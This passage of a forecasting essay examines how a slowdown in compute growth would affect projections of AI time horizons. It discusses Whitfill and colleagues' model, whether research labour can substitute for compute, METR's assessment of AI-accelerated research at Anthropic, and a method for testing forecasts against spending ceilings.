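The fitted ceilings were also extremely uncertain. For 2100, when nearly all the curves have levelled off, the 90% interval for computing power per dollar spans 37 powers of ten. Sandberg acknowledges that his S-curves assume a minimum cost per operation, and that physical limits need not imply one.

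### When a compute slowdown hits twice

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, connect compute to METR's time horizon through two equations:

horizon = F(A × C)

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

C is training compute and E is the compute used for experiments. A is the efficiency of the algorithms, so doubling A has the same effect as doubling C. λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The second equation holds once growth has been steady for a while.

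In this model, researchers find better algorithms only by running more experiments. If a company's total compute grows more slowly, its training runs grow more slowly and its algorithms improve more slowly. Whitfill and colleagues show that the horizon's growth rate is then proportional to that of compute, so if compute grows half as fast, the horizon does too.

The proportionality depends on F being a power law, so that each doubling of effective compute multiplies the horizon by the same factor. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each with models that differ in compute but share algorithms. A single slope accounted for 91% of the variation within the families, or 95% after a correction for how efficiently developers had used the compute. Each doubling of compute raised the horizon by about 37%. The largest models fell slightly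 below the line, which suggests that returns may diminish.

The main scenario uses OpenAI's projection of its compute spending up to 2030, in which growth stays near its old rate until about 2028 and then slows. A one-month horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability it arrives seven years later than on the old trend. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown. With diminishing returns, the delay for a one-week horizon grows from two years to seven.

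The same rule can be applied to newer numbers. METR's best measured horizon in November 2026 was 27 hours, and reaching 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, would take 6.2 more doublings. Suppose that until the end of 2028 compute grows fivefold a year and the horizon doubles every seven months, the pace that Whitfill and colleagues assumed. At that point, 2.6 doublings would remain. They would take 18 months if compute kept growing at the same rate, 36 months if its growth halved on a logarithmic scale (to 2.2-fold a year), and 73 months if spending stopped rising and only price-performance improved, by 49% a year.

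The next table adds a horizon of ten working years, and the faster pace of 3.6 months that Kinniment and colleagues measured in November.

| Horizon and current doubling time | Compute keeps growing fivefold | 2.2-fold from 2029 | 1.49-fold from 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year, 7 months | mid-2030 | early 2032 | early 2035 |
| Ten years, 7 months | mid-2032 | late 2035 | late 2042 |
| One year, 3.6 months | autumn 2028 | autumn 2028 | autumn 2028 |
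| Ten years, 3.6 months | autumn 2029 | mid-2030 | start of 2032 |

If AI improves at the faster pace, it reaches the one-year horizon before growth in compute begins to slow. How fast AI improves over the next two years can therefore matter more than how sharply compute growth slows afterwards.

The faster pace is also a problem for the model. Horizons now double about twice as fast as Whitfill and colleagues assumed, although training compute has kept growing at about the same rate since 2020. Something other than compute must have contributed. Possible causes include a change in how developers train models, especially the use of reinforcement learning, and the work that AI now does in AI research.

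### Can research labour replace compute?

Whitfill and colleagues leave research labour out of their main model, partly for simplicity and partly because they think it plausible that compute is the main constraint. In an appendix, they add labour and give it two-thirds of the weight in algorithmic research, based on an estimate for OpenAI, whose staff had been growing 1.6-fold a year. If that staff growth continues while compute growth halves, the horizon's growth falls by about 45% instead of 50%.

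The small difference comes from assuming that labour grows only as fast as a company hires people. AI systems that do research could make labour grow much faster. With the same parameters, if compute growth fell from 5-fold to 2.2-fold a year, effective research labour would have to grow about 8-fold a year to keep the horizon on its old path. If compute growth fell to 1.4-fold, labour would have to grow 22-fold a year. A single large gain would help for a while, but labour would have to keep growing at these rates for as long as compute grew slowly.

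Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers the extreme case, in which hardware stops improving and AI systems do all the research. Better software then gives a company more and better AI researchers, who improve the software further. But the easiest improvements come first, which weakens this loop over time. Forethought estimates that the efficiency of language models doubles about every six months and that research effort has grown more slowly. It concludes that the loop would probably be strong enough for progress to accelerate.

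Critics reply that experiment compute grew during the same years and may explain much of the progress. Researchers can come up with ideas faster than a limited supply of compute lets them test those ideas. Forethought accepts that a fixed supply of compute would limit the number of experiments and that training a new model could take months, but argues that better algorithms also make experiments and training runs faster and reduce the compute they need.

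Under the parameters from OpenAI, doubling research labour while compute stays fixed eventually makes algorithms only about 1.6 times as efficient (2 to the power 0.67 × 0.95). If doubling efficiency just let the company run twice as many AI researchers, each round of improvement would be smaller than the last, and progress would slow down. For the loop to speed up, each doubling of efficiency would have to at least triple effective research labour. That could happen if better algorithms also make each AI researcher more capable, and Forethought thinks gains in capability may be the larger part of software progress. The parameters are too rough to settle the dispute.

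### The evidence from Anthropic

In late 2026 METR staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks to try to measure how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute and staffing. They estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

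METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Its estimate of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. Most of the evidence also concerns well-defined tasks.

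Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other AI developers. The redactions matter most for the 80% figure, because they cover METR's reasons for attributing the speed-up to AI.

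Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if AI has doubled the pace of progress in capabilities, it must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Capabilities depend on training compute as well as algorithms, so doubling the pace through algorithms alone requires algorithmic progress to become 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it. If labour and experiment compute matter equally to algorithmic progress and only labour increases, labour has to rise by the square of that speed-up, or 4-fold to 9-fold.

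She then raises the figure to perhaps 10-fold, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic employees informally report a speed-up of about 12-fold. But the result depends on the weight given to labour. With the two-thirds weight from the OpenAI estimate, the initial requirement would be only about 3-fold to 5-fold.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, now expects AI to automate AI research much sooner, because it is already better at the work than he had realised and is improving faster. He has changed his mind less about whether progress would then keep accelerating on fixed hardware. A doubling of the pace of progress without a matching rise in compute growth counts against the view that the scarcer input strictly limits research, but it leaves open a weaker version in which compute becomes the bottleneck later. Some algorithms may also work only at larger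 scales, so researchers with a fixed amount of compute might never find them.

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But it studied the effect of extra research labour while Anthropic's spending on compute was growing about fourfold a year, so the study could not show whether labour can make up for compute that has stopped growing. A better test would be a company whose compute stays flat for a year while its AI researchers keep improving.

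### More chance soon, a longer wait later

A slowdown in compute growth changes the shape of a forecast as well as its median. Suppose a major advance needs an unknown amount of training compute, between today's largest run and a million times as much, and the threshold is equally likely to fall in each of the six powers of ten. If the largest run grows fivefold a year, developers cover 0.7 of a power of ten annually, which gives them a 12% chance of reaching the threshold each year. If it grows 1.49-fold a year, the yearly chance is 3%.

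| Chance that the advance has happened | Fivefold growth throughout | 1.49-fold from 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | early 2029 | mid-2029 |
| 50% | 2031 | 2038 |
| 90% | 2034 | 2052 |

The six powers of ten are an assumption, and better algorithms would bring all the dates forward. The slowdown delays the 25% date by only a few months but the 90% date by about 17 years. The advance has a 23% chance of happening in the two years before the slowdown, the same as in the following eight years combined. If it hasn't happened by 2029, the median remaining wait is 13 years with the slowdown and about three years without it.

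Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* projects a change of roughly this size. It estimates that a $140 billion training system in 2028 could train models with about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. By then, compute would have grown 3.55-fold a year for six years, or about 2,000-fold in total. If funding then stops rising and price-performance improves 1.4-fold a year, the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

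A reader commenting on the essay instead estimated growth after 2028 from the supply of chips, assuming that production rises 1.3-fold a year and that chips improve 1.2-fold a year. Compute would then grow 1.56-fold a year, and the second 2,000-fold increase would arrive around 2045. Nesov accepted a similar date after allowing for spending that grows 10% a year, but he doubted that growth would be smooth and expected a slump in the early 2030s followed by a recovery.

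That discussion raises two other objections. If demand stalls, chip makers may have to cut their profit margins, which Nesov estimates would save at most about three years. But stalled sales would leave less money for developing better chips, so price-performance might improve more slowly than 1.4-fold a year. Nesov's scenario also assumes no transformative advance before the mid-2040s, an assumption he does not particularly expect to hold.

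Growth in capabilities can slow even while compute grows steadily. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay about METR's January 2026 update, predicted that growth in time horizons would slow in 2026 or 2027 from about tenfold a year. The slowdown would come once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute and developers could no longer expand it so quickly. METR's 3.6-month doubling time in November still amounts to tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown had not yet appeared.

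### How to test a forecast against a ceiling

A forecaster can check how much an S-curve matters in four steps.

1. Name the quantity, with its current level and growth rate. Here it is yearly investment in AI chips and data centres, at about 1% of world output and growing 70% a year.
2. Name the ceiling, preferably as a range. Here it is the earlier guess of 5% to 20% of world output.
3. Give evidence for the ceiling that does not come from fitting the curve. For investment, this could be the income of the companies that pay and the amount that lenders will risk.
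4. Work out the result at the forecast's date under both an exponential and an S-curve.

The table shows the fourth step for the computing capacity bought per year, if price-performance improves by 49% a year.

| Ceiling on investment, share of world output | Growth in capacity bought after 3 years | After 8 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11-fold | 120-fold |
| 10% | 13-fold | 220-fold |
| 20% | 15-fold | 400-fold |
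| None (exponential) | 16-fold | 1,700-fold |

After three years, even the lowest ceiling reduces the result by only about a third. With a ceiling of 10%, capacity reaches the level the exponential predicts for year three about four months late. After eight years, staying on the exponential would require spending 70% of world output, so a forecast for the mid-2030s has to include some limit on spending. The forecaster also has to decide how much of the lost compute could be replaced by research labour.
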